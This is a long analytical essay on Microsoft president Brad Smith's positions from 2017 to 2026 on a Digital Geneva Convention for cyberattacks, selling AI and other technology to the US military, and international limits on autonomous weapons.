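# Brad Smith on cyber norms, military AI and autonomous weapons, 2017–2026

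## The 2017 proposal for a Digital Geneva Convention

Brad Smith is the president of Microsoft and its main representative to governments; in 2017 he was also its chief legal officer. On 14 February 2017, at the RSA Conference, an annual computer security conference in San Francisco, he called for a treaty that would bar governments from launching cyberattacks on civilians, companies and critical infrastructure in peacetime. He named it the Digital Geneva Convention, after the 1949 convention that protects civilians in war. In the same speech he asked technology companies to pledge to defend customers in every country and not to help any government attack them, which he said would make the industry a neutral "Digital Switzerland".

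### The problem Smith described

Smith made his case in the speech and in a Microsoft post he published the same day, *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017). He began by describing how the targets of state hacking had changed. Governments had long broken into foreign networks for military and economic secrets, but in 2014 North Korea attacked Sony in retaliation for a film. Disputes over the theft of company secrets followed in 2015, and hacking connected to elections in 2016. Smith observed that states had accepted a duty since 1949 to protect civilians in war, but were now attacking them in peacetime.

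The attacks also passed through submarine cables, data centres, laptops and phones that companies and individuals own, so the people who respond first to a state's attack usually work for a company. Smith gave the example of a group with links to a government that had registered web domains imitating Microsoft's trademarks. Microsoft went to a US federal court, won control of the domains and cut the hackers off from the data they were collecting. Between the summer of 2016 and February 2017, it took down 60 domains in 49 countries. Smith thought such work was necessary but not enough, because governments kept spending more on offence.

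### What he asked of governments

Smith wanted binding law that built on rules states had already accepted voluntarily. In July 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries recommended norms of state behaviour, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. Two months later the United States and China each promised not to steal companies' intellectual property by hacking, and the Group of 20 then affirmed the same principle. In April 2017, after the Group of 7 issued its own declaration, Smith (2017) complained that the trouble with such norms was that they were voluntary.

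At the core of the treaty, governments would promise not to attack the private sector or critical infrastructure. Two months after the speech, Microsoft's policy paper *A Digital Geneva Convention to protect cyberspace* listed hospitals, electricity companies, financial transactions and cloud services as off limits, along with the personal accounts of journalists and of citizens involved in elections. Another clause would extend the US–China promise on intellectual property to every state that joined, but it covered only theft meant to give other companies a competitive advantage. Nothing on the list forbade governments to spy on each other.

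Another clause dealt with software flaws. An intelligence agency that finds an unknown flaw in Windows can report it to Microsoft, which then repairs it for everyone, or keep it secret as a way into other people's computers. In February Smith wanted the treaty to require governments to report flaws to the vendor "rather than stockpile, sell or exploit them". Under the softer April wording, states would adopt a clear policy on "acquiring, retaining, securing, using, and reporting" flaws, with a strong mandate to report them. This left room for states to keep some flaws secret.

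In May 2017, the WannaCry malware gave Smith a better argument for this clause than any in his speech. It hit more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. As Phoebe Whitlock recounted in SCL's *Lecture Report* (2017), the US National Security Agency had built the underlying tool to exploit a weakness in Windows, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it and put it online. British hospitals diverted ambulances and cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the clause, since secret flaws in Windows damage its product, but in this case the flaw also harmed patients.

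Governments would also have to help private defenders detect, contain and recover from attacks. In the April paper, Microsoft asked them to keep cyber weapons "limited, precise, and not reusable", to stop the weapons from spreading and to avoid mass damage to civilian infrastructure. Smith's proposal was therefore a form of arms control, and it accepted from the start that states would hold cyber weapons and sometimes use them.

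The last part of the proposal was an independent organisation that would investigate major attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Smith modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Microsoft had made the comparison in a June 2016 paper. According to CyberScoop, Microsoft admired the agency's technical expertise and its inspectors' use of settled criteria to verify compliance with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

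The design moved away from that model within weeks. In February Smith described a body that spanned the public and private sectors. By April, Microsoft's *An attribution organization to strengthen trust online* called for a non-governmental group, led by the private sector, whose reports no government could veto. The group would take only the most serious cases and name the attacker, leaving any punishment to governments. The RAND Corporation, a US think tank, proposed a similar consortium that year. The Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, reported that states were to be kept out because, as members, they would steer the body away from cases that exposed their own operations. An organisation without states is more independent, but it lacks the government consent to inspection that makes the IAEA work.

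### How far the Geneva analogy holds

The Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in war, especially those in the hands of an enemy army or under occupation. It also protects civilian hospitals and gives the International Committee of the Red Cross a recognised role. It binds 196 countries, as MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* pointed out. Smith borrowed the ideas of protecting civilians on every side and having a private organisation help put that protection into practice. His list of forbidden targets is closer to the Additional Protocol of 1977, which contains the detailed rules against attacking civilian objects.

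Lawyers quickly noticed that the Geneva Conventions belong to the law of war, also called international humanitarian law. Gurova (2017) objected that this law applies only in armed conflict, whereas Smith wanted rules for peacetime. Smith replied in Microsoft's *We need to modernize international agreements to create a safer digital world* (2017) that this gap was the reason for a new treaty. Outside armed conflict, he wrote, the protections of humanitarian law may not apply, and states dispute what the remaining rules mean. The UN Charter forbids the use of "force" without defining it, and some lawyers read the word as covering only physical violence. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of how existing law applies to cyber operations, reports that its experts could not agree on whether the Charter covers an attack that stops civilian infrastructure from working but breaks nothing. Smith's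 argument answers Gurova well, but it implies that the name "Geneva" is a metaphor and that the treaty would have to create law where the 1949 convention offers none.

Attribution is a harder problem, because hackers can often hide whom they work for, which an army shelling a town can seldom do. Whitlock doubted that anyone could enforce such a convention against anonymous attackers. Microsoft's answer was the attribution organisation, but the company's own later experience shows how difficult that job would be. In February 2021 Smith testified to the US Senate about an intrusion into government agencies and companies, which the US government had said was likely Russian. In his written testimony, Microsoft's *Strengthening the Nation's Cybersecurity*, he said that the company could not make a definitive attribution from the data it had seen. Microsoft sees more of the world's network traffic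 than almost anyone, so a body that relied on company data would have run into the same limit.

The analogy is weakest on verification. Microsoft pointed to the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as proof that states can manage dangerous weapons together, but inspectors under those treaties have materials and factories to examine. Cyber arsenals are clandestine and intangible, as Microsoft's Ciglic (2017) wrote in *Why we urgently need a Digital Geneva Convention*, her argument for the treaty. No inspector could check whether a state's secret code was "limited" or "precise", so the attribution body could discover a breach only after an attack.

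### What he pledged for companies

Smith made the company pledge without waiting for the treaty. "We will assist and protect customers everywhere," he wrote in February 2017. "We will not aid in attacking customers anywhere." He called this "100 percent defense and zero percent offense" and said that Microsoft already worked this way. In his speech (Smith, 2017, *Transcript of Keynote Address at the RSA Conference 2017*), he added that the rule held "regardless of the government that may ask us to do so", which on its face included the United States.

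Smith was talking about cybersecurity throughout, although some of these phrases sound broader. Read alone, his line about "attacking or assisting in attacking no one, anywhere, at any time" could be taken as a refusal of all military work, but the post introduces Digital Switzerland with the words "when it comes to cybersecurity". He mentioned artificial intelligence once in the speech, as an issue on which the industry was coming together, and did not discuss supplying armed forces. A company could keep the promise and still sell the US Department of Defense office software, cloud storage or AI, as long as it did not help with cyberattacks. Microsoft did sell to the US military, and Smith publicly defended this in October 2018.

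On 9 November 2017 Smith took the proposal to the United Nations in Geneva and cited an older precedent for the pledge. According to *Microsoft's Smith adds 'cyber Red Cross' to his 'digital Geneva Convention' call* (Waterman, 2017), he compared technology companies to the army medics whom European governments agreed to treat as neutrals in the 1860s. This comparison fits Smith's position better than the one with Switzerland, because the medics belonged to one army while treating the wounded of every army. But their neutrality depended on recognition by governments, and no government had offered companies anything similar.

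### The Tech Accord and the Paris Call

Companies acted before states did. *Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a post on the Michigan Journal of International Law blog, had described Digital Switzerland as the part of the plan most likely to succeed, because companies can set standards for themselves faster than states can negotiate. On 17 April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. SiliconANGLE (2018) reported that Apple, Google and Amazon were not among them. The accord had 150 signatories by June 2026, according to its *Year 8 Report*.

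The companies signed a weaker promise than the one Microsoft had drafted. Microsoft's policy paper *A Tech Accord to protect people in cyberspace* (2017) called for signatories to refuse to help any government attack the information infrastructure "of any customer anywhere in the world" or exploit mass-market products. The 2018 text, which Microsoft presented in *34 companies stand up for cybersecurity with a tech accord* (2018), rules out helping governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises". It keeps a general commitment to protect products against tampering and exploitation. But a foreign military command may well be a technology company's customer, and few people would call it an innocent enterprise. A signatory could help its government hack that command without violating the accord's wording, though it would break the promise Smith made at RSA.

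In August 2026, as more governments were adopting offensive cyber strategies, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord restated its "no offense" principle and rejected private "hack back", meaning retaliation by companies outside their own networks. It put government-led disruption under clear legal authority in a separate category, and accepted that this might include "lawfully bounded private-sector technical assistance". Helping the police to dismantle a criminal network is very different from attacking a hospital, but it is still hard to reconcile with zero percent offence.

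Governments came closest to Smith's idea in the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron of France launched in November 2018. It is a non-binding declaration of principles, open to states, companies and civil society. Microsoft and more than 50 governments backed it at the start. The United States, Russia and China did not, though the United States joined in 2021.

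### Why no treaty exists in 2026

No binding treaty of the kind Smith described exists. The convention against cybercrime that the UN adopted in 2024 covers criminal investigations and evidence sharing, and places no general limit on what states do to each other's civilians. The UN also has a new permanent forum on state behaviour, the Global Mechanism, which held its first substantive session in July 2026. The forum works by consensus, so every state has an effective veto. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* found that states were still split between those that want binding rules and those that think the existing framework is sufficient.

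Russia is now the leading advocate of a binding treaty and has made the only current proposal, according to Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart (2026) in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?*. The US government opposes any negotiation, as does the Tech Accord, which Ashton-Hart heads. The Tech Accord argues that the Russian text would give governments sweeping powers over the internet. Smith raised a related concern in April 2017, when he wrote that governments must not use a treaty to introduce new limits on content.

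Most UN members have resisted the Russian proposal, and several of the objections that Pavlova and colleagues list would also apply to Smith's treaty. Opponents say that existing international law already covers cyberspace and that a new treaty could cast doubt on older ones, including the Geneva Conventions. They also argue that negotiators cannot classify software as a weapon, because the same software serves both attack and defence, and that norms need time to mature before anyone makes them binding. Smith had partial answers. He wanted governments to clarify existing law and fill its gaps, and Microsoft accepted voluntary agreements as steps towards a treaty. He also said in November 2017 that the project could take up to a decade.

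Smith's answer on compliance is less convincing. He expected governments to stop breaking the rules once the world could see who had broken them. Yet the attribution body he wanted would have had no power to punish anyone, and the governments it exposed would also have decided whether to create the treaty. Pavlova and colleagues argue that Russia and other states already violate binding obligations, so another binding text would change little unless violators faced consequences. They add that the major cyber powers have little interest in limiting their own freedom of action. China, for instance, praised Russia's draft as a good foundation but insisted on deleting from a UN report a paragraph that made states responsible for proxies operating from their territory.

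## The October 2018 defence of selling AI to the US military

Smith's 2017 pledge left open whether Microsoft should sell its products to armed forces. In 2018, staff protests at Google and then at Microsoft pushed him to answer publicly. On 26 October, in the Microsoft post *Technology and the US military*, he promised the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) the best technology Microsoft makes, with no exception for artificial intelligence.

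### From Project Maven to Smith's post

The protests began over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. In September 2017 Google had signed an 18-month contract to work on it. More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract, and at least a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). The Intercept (2018) reported the same day that Google had not committed to refusing other military AI contracts. Six days later Google published a set of AI principles that ruled out work on weapons.

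On 8 October Google also withdrew from a much larger competition, for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract. JEDI was to move the Pentagon's data and computing onto a single company's cloud, for up to $10 billion over ten years. In a statement printed in The Next Web's *Google pulls plug on $10 billion Pentagon cloud deal* (2018), Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its AI principles and that it lacked government certifications for parts of the contract. It also objected on commercial grounds, because it wanted the Pentagon to split the work among several suppliers. Some industry experts suspected Google of claiming moral credit for leaving a competition it was unlikely to win.

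Microsoft submitted its JEDI bid on 12 October, the day of the deadline. A few hours later an anonymous group of employees posted an open letter urging it not to compete. Microsoft said it could not verify the letter, but Medium, which hosted it, confirmed to The Hill that Microsoft employees had written it (*Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*). Nobody disclosed how many. The employees quoted John Gibson, the Pentagon's chief management officer, as saying that JEDI was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". They asked how the people who build Microsoft's services would know whether their work was aiding "profiling, surveillance, or killing" (Gizmodo, *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*).

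Smith and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, discussed the matter with staff at a monthly meeting on 25 October, and Smith published his post the next day. Microsoft did not reconsider its decision on either occasion. Smith wrote that the company had "readily decided this summer" to bid, and he told the New York Times, "This was not a hard decision." The newspaper's report is preserved in Asymmetric Dialogue's *Microsoft, unlike Google, will sell Pentagon artificial intelligence, other advanced technology* (2018).

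### Smith's argument

Smith argued that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology. He acknowledged that AI raises real ethical questions about warfare, including about weapons that act on their own. He thought civilian institutions should settle these questions because they control the US military, and that a company that stops selling to the military gives up some of its chance to influence the answers. He concluded that Microsoft should keep selling while pressing for good rules.

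Smith supported the duty to equip the military by citing the Civil War, the Second World War and the armed forces' work after natural disasters, though he conceded that the military's record was not perfect. Many people share this value judgement, but it supports supplying the military in general and does not settle whether Microsoft should supply every product for every purpose. It also applies only to the United States. When the Times asked whether Microsoft would sell all its products to China's army, Smith would not say, and called it an issue "we are going to have to work through". Nadella put the principle more broadly in February 2019, when he told CNN (2019) that Microsoft would not withhold technology from "institutions that we have elected in democracies", which would give any elected government a claim on Microsoft's products.

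On ethics, Smith wrote that no military wants to wake up and find that machines have started a war. He compared AI with chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber weapons, and said that laws on the use of weapons technology had repeatedly proved vital. The comparison supports stricter limits than he asked for, because states went on to ban chemical and biological weapons outright, while his post proposed no rule for AI. Twelve days later, at a conference in Lisbon, he said that autonomous weapons and facial recognition badly needed federal regulation (Versano and Heath, 2018). He did not specify the limits he wanted on autonomous weapons until later.

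Smith is right that the president, Congress and the courts have authority over the US military. Nadella applied this to companies when he said that the decision to supply the Army was "not about taking arbitrary action by a single company". But officials need information to use their authority well. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, found that Congress and the public often cannot learn which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. The Pentagon keeps its AI inventories secret, and because companies own many of the systems, it may itself lack the data to check them. A company that refuses to sell also does not overrule an elected government, which can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did after Google left Maven.

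### Whether selling brings influence

Smith argued that officials listen more to a supplier than to a company that has withdrawn. In Lisbon he said that Microsoft would be "more persuasive if we're engaged than if we withdraw". He told the Times that "we can't control how the U.S. military uses our technology", adding that Microsoft expected a chance to influence the discussion but that the outcome was "not up to us".

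That is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence could support it. Such evidence might be a law or Pentagon rule that officials adopted or tightened at Microsoft's urging, a contract that excluded some use because Microsoft insisted, or a project that the military changed after the company objected. There would also have to be some reason to think that a company that didn't sell to the military could not have achieved the same.

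There is good evidence that Smith had access to policymakers. In February 2021, he gave the Senate Armed Services Committee his views on emerging technology and national security (Smith 2021, *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*), but the invitation to testify does not show that he changed any rule. Toh and Ayoub offer broader support for the idea that suppliers have influence. They found that industry leaders are taking a growing part in policy on how the Pentagon buys, tests and oversees the technologies they sell. However, the executives they describe mostly want the military to adopt AI faster, and the Pentagon has meanwhile cut back its testing of major weapons and its work on assessing risks to civilians. Their report covers the whole industry and singles out the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril, not Microsoft. Still, if suppliers shape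 policy mainly in favour of speed, their influence offers little reassurance to someone who wants restraint.

Microsoft's history before 2018 also weakens Smith's defence. The company had supplied the Pentagon for four decades when he proposed the Digital Geneva Convention, yet according to the Times the US government resisted the idea because it did not want to limit a president's options for using cyberweapons. Microsoft had made itself heard on surveillance by suing the government over emails stored abroad, until Congress passed a law that made the case moot. It had standing to sue because it held customers' data, so a company that sold nothing to the military could have sued on the same grounds.

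Google's experience partly shows what a company loses by leaving the defence market. In the summer of 2018, Microsoft's leaders concluded that Google was giving up any real say in how the weapons would be used. But a Google vice-president, Milo Medin, sat on a defence advisory board that year, as Columbia Journalism Review noted, and in 2020 Google won a cybersecurity contract from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies. Refusing particular projects evidently did not exclude Google from defence work. Because Google never left the market altogether, its case cannot show what Microsoft would have lost by withdrawing completely.

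More recent evidence is mixed. In March 2026 Microsoft asked a federal judge to block the Pentagon's ban on the AI company Anthropic as it applied to existing contracts, so it was willing to oppose its customer in public. In July 2026 Smith complained to Fortune (2026) that the United States had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He was talking about AI policy in general, not warfare, but nearly eight years after he promised to use Microsoft's voice to obtain good rules, he did not think the country had them. Nothing in this record shows that Microsoft's position as a supplier led to any limit on military AI, so Smith's central premise remains unproven.

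Smith's critics also have an empirical problem, because Google's departure did not stop Maven. The employees who wrote the JEDI letter anticipated the objection that another company would take the contract. They asked workers elsewhere to refuse too, and wrote that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position", as Computer Weekly's *Microsoft staff allegedly pen open letter urging firm to drop bid* reported. This answers the moral point, but a boycott would work only if most of the capable suppliers joined it, and Amazon and Microsoft did not intend to.

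### The limits that employees asked for

Smith's post did not name any use that Microsoft would refuse, although the employees had asked for guidelines on "which uses of our technology are acceptable, and which are off the table", as quoted in Defense One's *Microsoft bids on JEDI, declares commitment to DOD tech*. They had also asked Microsoft's internal AI ethics committee to review the bid. Computerworld's *Should Microsoft help the Pentagon ‘increase lethality’?* (2018) said there were strong moral arguments on both sides about the contract, but faulted the company for refusing the review.

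Smith and Harry Shum, the head of Microsoft's AI research group, had presented the company's AI principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusivity, transparency, and accountability. These principles cover how a system should work but do not limit what it may be used for, so an accurate, secure and well-documented system for choosing bombing targets could meet most of them.

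Smith told employees that anyone who objected to a project could ask to move to another, with help from the personnel department. This respects individual conscience, and Smith acknowledged that some staff were citizens of other countries. He later described an email from an employee who had grown up in Belgrade, which NATO bombed in 1999. But a transfer does not stop the sale, and it helps only employees who know what their work is for. Engineers who improve a general cloud service usually cannot tell which customer will use it to plan an attack.

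One practical argument for Smith's silence is that a supplier would struggle to police a list of forbidden uses on classified networks. A cloud like JEDI would carry everything from routine file transfers to automated analysis of surveillance images. Even so, Microsoft could have written limits into a contract, or declined to build products designed for a purpose it rejected.

Google had tried the second approach. Its principles of June 2018 ruled out "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, along with surveillance that violated international norms. They still allowed AI likely to cause overall harm if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, and Google assured its cloud customers that it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. On 4 February 2025 it deleted the commitments on weapons and surveillance.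 Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons* reported that the company cited the need to support the national security of democracies, which is close to what Nadella had said six years earlier.

Google has turned down military work since then. In February 2026 it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its proposal had been among the successful ones. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg Government's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). A company can therefore still refuse a contract after dropping a published limit. The published limit was useful while it lasted because employees and outsiders could compare Google's contracts with it, whereas Microsoft's employees had no such text in 2018.

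### The 2018 commitment and the 2017 pledge

Smith strengthened the commitment on 1 December 2018, when he told the Reagan National Defense Forum in California that Microsoft would give the US military access to "the best technology … all the technology we create. Full stop." In October he had promised only "the best technology that we create". The new wording made no exception for products that Microsoft might want to withhold. Smith said he was open to hearing workers' views, but mentioned no change of policy in response to them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft will give the U.S. military access to ‘all the technology we create’* (2018).

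How far Smith's 2018 defence conflicts with his 2017 promises depends on the promise. In 2017 he promised to "assist and protect customers everywhere" and to provide software patches to all users, whoever was attacking them. Nothing he said in 2018 contradicts that, since Microsoft can sell cloud services to the Pentagon and still fix a flaw in a Russian hospital's copy of Windows.

Smith had also promised not to "aid in attacking customers anywhere". He was speaking of cybersecurity, so the promise covers cyberattacks but not air strikes planned on Microsoft software. The US military conducts offensive cyber operations, and many of its possible targets run Microsoft products. According to CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI*, JEDI was to serve both the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks, and Smith did not exclude the military's hackers from the technology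 he offered. He never defined "aid", so it is unclear whether renting them computing power would count.

Smith's "full stop" commitment to the military conflicts more clearly with "zero percent offense" and with the pledge in Microsoft's 2017 post to make no effort "to assist in offensive actions anywhere". A company that supplies an armed force with everything it makes will assist some offensive actions, including some in cyberspace. The commitment and the pledge are compatible only if Smith made an unstated exception, either to the pledge for general-purpose products or to the "full stop" for cyber operations.

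The 2018 defence also departed from the neutrality Smith had urged in 2017, when he wanted the industry to refuse such help whichever government asked and to keep the world's trust as a "Digital Switzerland". He now gave the US government a special claim on Microsoft because the company was founded and based in the United States. He knew how this might look abroad, since he and other executives had observed that China would not accept American AI code, for fear that Washington would switch it off in a conflict or that the code would send information to the Pentagon.

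The 2018 post was nevertheless consistent with Microsoft's existing practice. Smith wrote that the armed forces already used its technology throughout their "field operations, bases, ships, aircraft and training facilities". This was also true in February 2017, when he said that zero percent offence had been "fundamental to our approach". Either that statement was false, or he never meant it to cover ordinary sales to armed forces. His wording in 2017 favours the narrower meaning. On that reading, the 2018 post was new in that it defended military sales openly, extended the defence to AI, and attached no conditions.

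### What Microsoft sold

The Pentagon awarded JEDI to Microsoft on 25 October 2019, surprising analysts who had expected Amazon to win. The initial award was for $1 million. Amazon argued in litigation that outside influence had decided the result. On 6 July 2021 the Pentagon cancelled the contract, saying it no longer met the department's needs (Nix and Capaccio, 2021).

The Pentagon awarded its successor, the Joint Warfighter Cloud Capability, to four companies in December 2022, in a deal worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). Google returned to the kind of work it had said might breach its principles, while those principles were still in force. It also got the split among suppliers that it had asked for in 2018. The Pentagon remains a large buyer of Microsoft's everyday software too, and in May 2026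 it announced a five-year agreement worth $9.69 billion for licences from Microsoft and other suppliers.

Microsoft also took on some of the work that Google had given up. According to Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft received about $30 million in Maven-related contracts from 2019, and Amazon received about $20 million from 2020. Google's original contract had been worth $9 million. Neither Microsoft nor Amazon advertised the work. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who had resigned in 2018, found the contracts in public records. Maven has since become a permanent programme, and Toh and Ayoub report that the military has used capabilities developed under it to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. The public record does not show whether Microsoft's work played any part in those strikes.

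The headset contract brought Microsoft closest to combat. On 28 November 2018, a month after Smith's post, the Army awarded the company $480 million to adapt HoloLens, an augmented reality headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. Microsoft had to deliver 2,500 headsets within two years, and the Army might eventually buy more than 100,000. A Microsoft spokesperson told Fortune (2018) that the technology would give troops "more and better information to make decisions", but the Army's documents called for "increased lethality, mobility and situational awareness" and listed targeting among the features the Army wanted. The headset was meant to help soldiers fight, but it was not an autonomous weapon, because a soldier would still decide whether to fire.

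On 22 February 2019 employees circulated a letter to Nadella and Smith, which Gizmodo Australia published in full. They argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had "never crossed the line into weapons development" until now. They wanted the company to cancel the Army's HoloLens contract, stop developing weapons, publish a policy saying so, and appoint an external ethics board with the power to enforce it. They also argued that Smith's offer of transfers came too late for engineers who had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing that it would help architects and surgeons.

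The letter had about 50 signatures at first and more than 100 within days, at a company of roughly 130,000 people. Nadella replied on 25 February in the interview with CNN. He said Microsoft had made "a principled decision" to supply elected governments, and that the number of employees on either side, however large, was not the point. He promised to continue the dialogue with employees and kept the contract.

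The Army later enlarged the programme to as much as $22 billion for 120,000 headsets. According to Toh and Ayoub, Microsoft never produced an effective prototype, and the Army has since transferred the contract to Anduril.

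## The call for limits on autonomous weapons

In his 2018 post, Smith worried about machines starting a war but proposed no rule to prevent it. He came closer to proposing one in a September 2019 interview with the British newspaper The Telegraph. He expected autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack, to spread to many countries. According to Computing's *Microsoft president Brad Smith calls for international convention*, he wanted an international agreement to stop them from deciding "who to kill". He said civilians were already at risk and called for more urgent government action "in the form of a digital Geneva Convention".

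### The argument of *Tools and Weapons*

Smith gave the interview in the month he and Carol Ann Browne, Microsoft's senior director of communications, published *Tools and Weapons* (Smith and Browne, 2019). In it, they argue that governments have left digital technology largely unregulated for decades and should stop doing so. AI and Faith's review, *TOOLS AND WEAPONS*, reports that Smith considered AI the field most in need of both government action and self-regulation by companies.

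In their conclusion, Smith and Browne ask governments to regulate themselves as well as companies, by agreeing on international rules that limit what states may do. They acknowledge that some countries will break such rules, as some have always broken arms control agreements since the late 1800s, but argue that the rest of the world can respond more effectively when a rule exists. They apply this argument to cybersecurity and disinformation, and list the Digital Geneva Convention among Microsoft's cybersecurity and privacy initiatives as "a long-term vision".

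Smith spoke about weapons more directly while promoting the book. He repeated his 2018 position to Bloomberg, saying that Microsoft would sell to the US military and also speak out on the "ethics and human rights implications of artificial intelligence and weapons". In the Telegraph interview, he also named a specific thing for governments to forbid.

### From cyberattacks to weapons

In 2017 "Digital Geneva Convention" meant a treaty against state cyberattacks in peacetime, and Smith kept that meaning when he also applied the phrase to weapons. In *What Chernobyl Can Teach Tech*, Kliment interviewed him about the book for GZERO Media, which Microsoft sponsors. Smith brought up the convention in that interview while discussing international work on cybersecurity and online safety. In November the New Statesman (2019) still described it as a plan to set the parameters of cyber warfare.

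The phrase could cover both malware and armed machines because Smith saw each as technology that people had turned into weapons. He told Kliment that no weapon in military history had hit as many countries in a day as WannaCry, and that AI was certain to make cyber weapons more powerful. The 2017 treaty, however, would have protected a list of targets, such as hospitals and power companies, against any cyberattack, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons would restrict how an armed force chooses its targets, including lawful ones.

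The name "Geneva" suits Smith's 2019 proposal for a weapons convention better than his 2017 proposal, because armies would use autonomous weapons mainly in war, where the Geneva Conventions already apply. But the 2019 proposal was much less detailed. Smith made it in a few remarks to a newspaper, whereas Microsoft had followed the 2017 speech with policy papers on what the treaty should contain and who should investigate violations. Smith had also promised in 2017 that Microsoft would not help governments attack its customers, but his 2019 call included no similar promise about weapons.

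### Starting a war and choosing a target

Smith warned in 2018 about machines starting wars and in 2019 about machines deciding whom to kill, and these dangers call for different rules. Suppose two countries are already at war, and a commander sends a drone over a stretch of road to destroy enemy trucks. The drone's software picks out a vehicle, classifies it as military and fires without anyone reviewing the choice. A ban on machines starting wars would not prevent this attack, because governments had already started the war, but a ban on machines deciding whom to kill would forbid it. The software chose the truck and therefore the people inside, who could be civilians fleeing the fighting.

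The second rule also has a gap. An automated system could detect what looks like an incoming attack and launch missiles at bases that officers listed years before. People would have chosen the targets, so the system would arguably not have decided whom to kill, but it would have started a war, perhaps over a false alarm. Anyone who shares both of Smith's worries therefore needs both rules. The 2019 rule would still constrain armies far more, because soldiers choose targets every day of a war, which starts only once.

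Neither rule would have stopped Microsoft's best-known military sales. Soldiers using the Army's HoloLens headset still decided whether to fire, Project Maven began as an aid to human analysts, and cloud computing has too many uses to count as a weapon. Smith could therefore call for the stricter ban without asking Microsoft to give up any of this business.

### What the rule would have to define

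A treaty would have to specify which decision it covers more precisely than the interview phrase "who to kill" does. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who later worked on weapons policy at the Pentagon, sorts weapons by the role people play in operating them. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only after a person approves. A supervised weapon attacks without approval, while a person watches and can step in. A fully autonomous weapon carries out its task with no communication back to its user. Most weapons in use are semi-autonomous, but Scharre finds that "a few cross the line", according to AI and Faith.

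Smith's wording would rule out fully autonomous weapons aimed at people. It would probably also rule out many supervised ones, because the machine still makes the choice and the supervisor can only object. Navies use supervised systems to shoot down incoming missiles because a sailor may be too slow to approve each shot, but these systems aim at objects, and few people want to ban them. A weapon that aims at an object with people in it, such as the truck in the example, is a harder case.

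A treaty would also have to specify which human must decide, and under what conditions. That person could be the officer who approves a particular strike or the commander who sent the drone out hours earlier. Even an officer who approves every strike may have only seconds to check what a computer proposes. At a conference in 2019, GeekWire reported, Smith spoke about the two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, which killed 346 people. The pilots were present but not in control, because faulty data led the aircraft's software to push the nose down repeatedly and they did not manage to overcome it in time. A useful definition of human control would have to require that the person has enough time and information to judge the attack, and the power to refuse it.

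Verification may be the most difficult part of limiting autonomous weapons. The same drone can wait for approval or attack on its own, depending on a software setting that its owner can change after inspectors leave. A state could log who approved each attack, but it would hold the logs itself. Investigators can find traces of a chemical weapon in soil or in victims' blood, but the damage from a drone strike seldom shows whether a person approved it. This difficulty weakens Smith and Browne's case for rules that some states will break, because other states can respond only to violations they can detect. It is a reason to expect less of a treaty but not to reject one, since a treaty could still change what law-abiding states buy and how they train their forces.

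### From a treaty to an emergency brake

Smith's written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in February 2021 proposed a digital defence strategy with seven objectives, none of which was an agreement on autonomous weapons. He mostly wanted the Pentagon to adopt new technology faster "to ensure American military supremacy". He thought China's greatest advantage was its speed at putting new technology, particularly AI, to use. He described how Microsoft was using graphics technology from its Xbox games business to build three-dimensional models that the Pentagon could use to train people and plan operations.

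Smith relied on the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020 to provide restraint. He called them "an ethical role model for the world" and wanted NATO members and other allies to adopt similar ones. Under these principles, military personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon free to decide whether a person must approve each attack. The Pentagon can also rewrite its principles at any time, and no ally's promise would restrain Russia or China. Smith did not withdraw his 2019 call, and it is consistent to support both a treaty and national principles. But before the senators who oversee the US military, he asked only for national principles, which are weaker than a treaty.

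By 2023 he was describing human control differently. "We have to ensure that A.I. remains subject to human control," he told CNBC that August (Taylor, 2023, *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*). He said that organisations, including the military, might use AI to automate something like critical infrastructure, and that people must be able to "slow things down or turn things off". He compared this to circuit breakers and the emergency brake on a school bus.

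Being able to stop a machine gives a person less control than making its decisions. The drone in the example chose the truck by itself, so it would violate the 2019 standard, but it would satisfy the 2023 standard if an operator could call it back at any moment. An emergency brake suits a power grid, where a fault may develop slowly enough for someone to intervene and engineers can often restore service afterwards. It offers less protection when a weapon makes a mistake, because the operator may notice only after the missile has hit.

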